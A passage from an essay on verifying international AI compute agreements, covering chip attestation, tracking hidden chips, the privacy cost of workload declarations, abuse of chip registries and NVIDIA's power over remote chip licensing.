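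Attestation has a more modest purpose in this plan, which is to let permitted work continue on chips that would otherwise be switched off. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, shutting down the operator's cluster would cost about $14 million a month. Barnett mentions an intermediate fallback, in which states show one another everything their chips run. That would keep the chips working but reveal far more than a certificate would.

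Consolidation fails if inspectors cannot find the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding them is the part of enforcement that would fail first as violations come to require less computing. Monitored chips remain about as easy to check, but the hidden sites that matter become smaller and harder to find.

Barnett reaches a compatible conclusion by listing 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett classes a failure of chip monitoring as reversible, the spread of untracked chips as difficult to reverse, and both progress in algorithms and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. The model is in that group because nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted. Training it might take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but running it might take only a few, so inspectors would then have to monitor much smaller clusters.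 A government that cannot do everything at once should therefore track chips first, because it can improve its certificates later but may never recover chips that have disappeared.

Ansari advises lawmakers to fund the missing research but not to pass laws that assume it has succeeded. In the meantime, domestic regulators can use billing records and customer checks. This advice seems right for mandatory attestation of whole clusters. It is less persuasive as a reason to delay certificates for single-server jobs, because a regulator could treat those certificates as one piece of evidence among several.

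### Secrecy, abuse and the power of chip makers

A complete workload declaration would show a competitor a company's research in detail, even without the weights. The GPU-hours spent on a new model could reveal when it will be ready. The usual reply is that confidential computing can release a verdict while keeping the details hidden. Baker and colleagues would also limit verification to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which would exempt most small companies and universities.

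That reply works well for a fixed claim, such as "no training run exceeded 10²⁴ operations", but less well for research agents, because someone has to read their logs. Ansari considers perfect privacy and perfect verification fundamentally in tension.

Military sites are even harder to verify. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept such inspections for AI today, but might if they thought the alternative was a race to catastrophe. Satellite images, power infrastructure and supply records could provide some reassurance about sites that remain closed to inspectors.

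Another objection is that an oppressive government could use a chip registry to find and suppress work it dislikes, and that large AI companies could press for approval rules that only they can afford to follow. Baker and colleagues propose to restrict what monitoring devices can collect and to require several parties to approve any enforcement action. Attestation can also be less intrusive than an inspector with access to everything, because the two sides can agree on a short list of fields that a report may contain. But whoever approves the reference values decides which programs may run, so developers would need a way to appeal, and approval would have to be quick and cheap enough for small companies.

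The chip maker's power especially worries importing countries. Every check of a GPU report already depends on NVIDIA, which American law can compel. Some proposals would go further and require chips to renew a license. In one scheme that Ansari describes, a GPU whose license expired would run at 1% of its normal performance. Many states would not accept another country's control over their computing.

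One reply is to require approval from several governments before anyone can disable a chip. Ansari rates such shared control as speculative, with no prototype and no settled answer for what happens when one government fails to respond. A simpler solution is to keep verification separate from enforcement. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities but cannot switch them off remotely, and attestation does not require that power either. The parties would still depend on NVIDIA for certificates and reference values, but each could keep its own dated copies and notice if the company later changed them.
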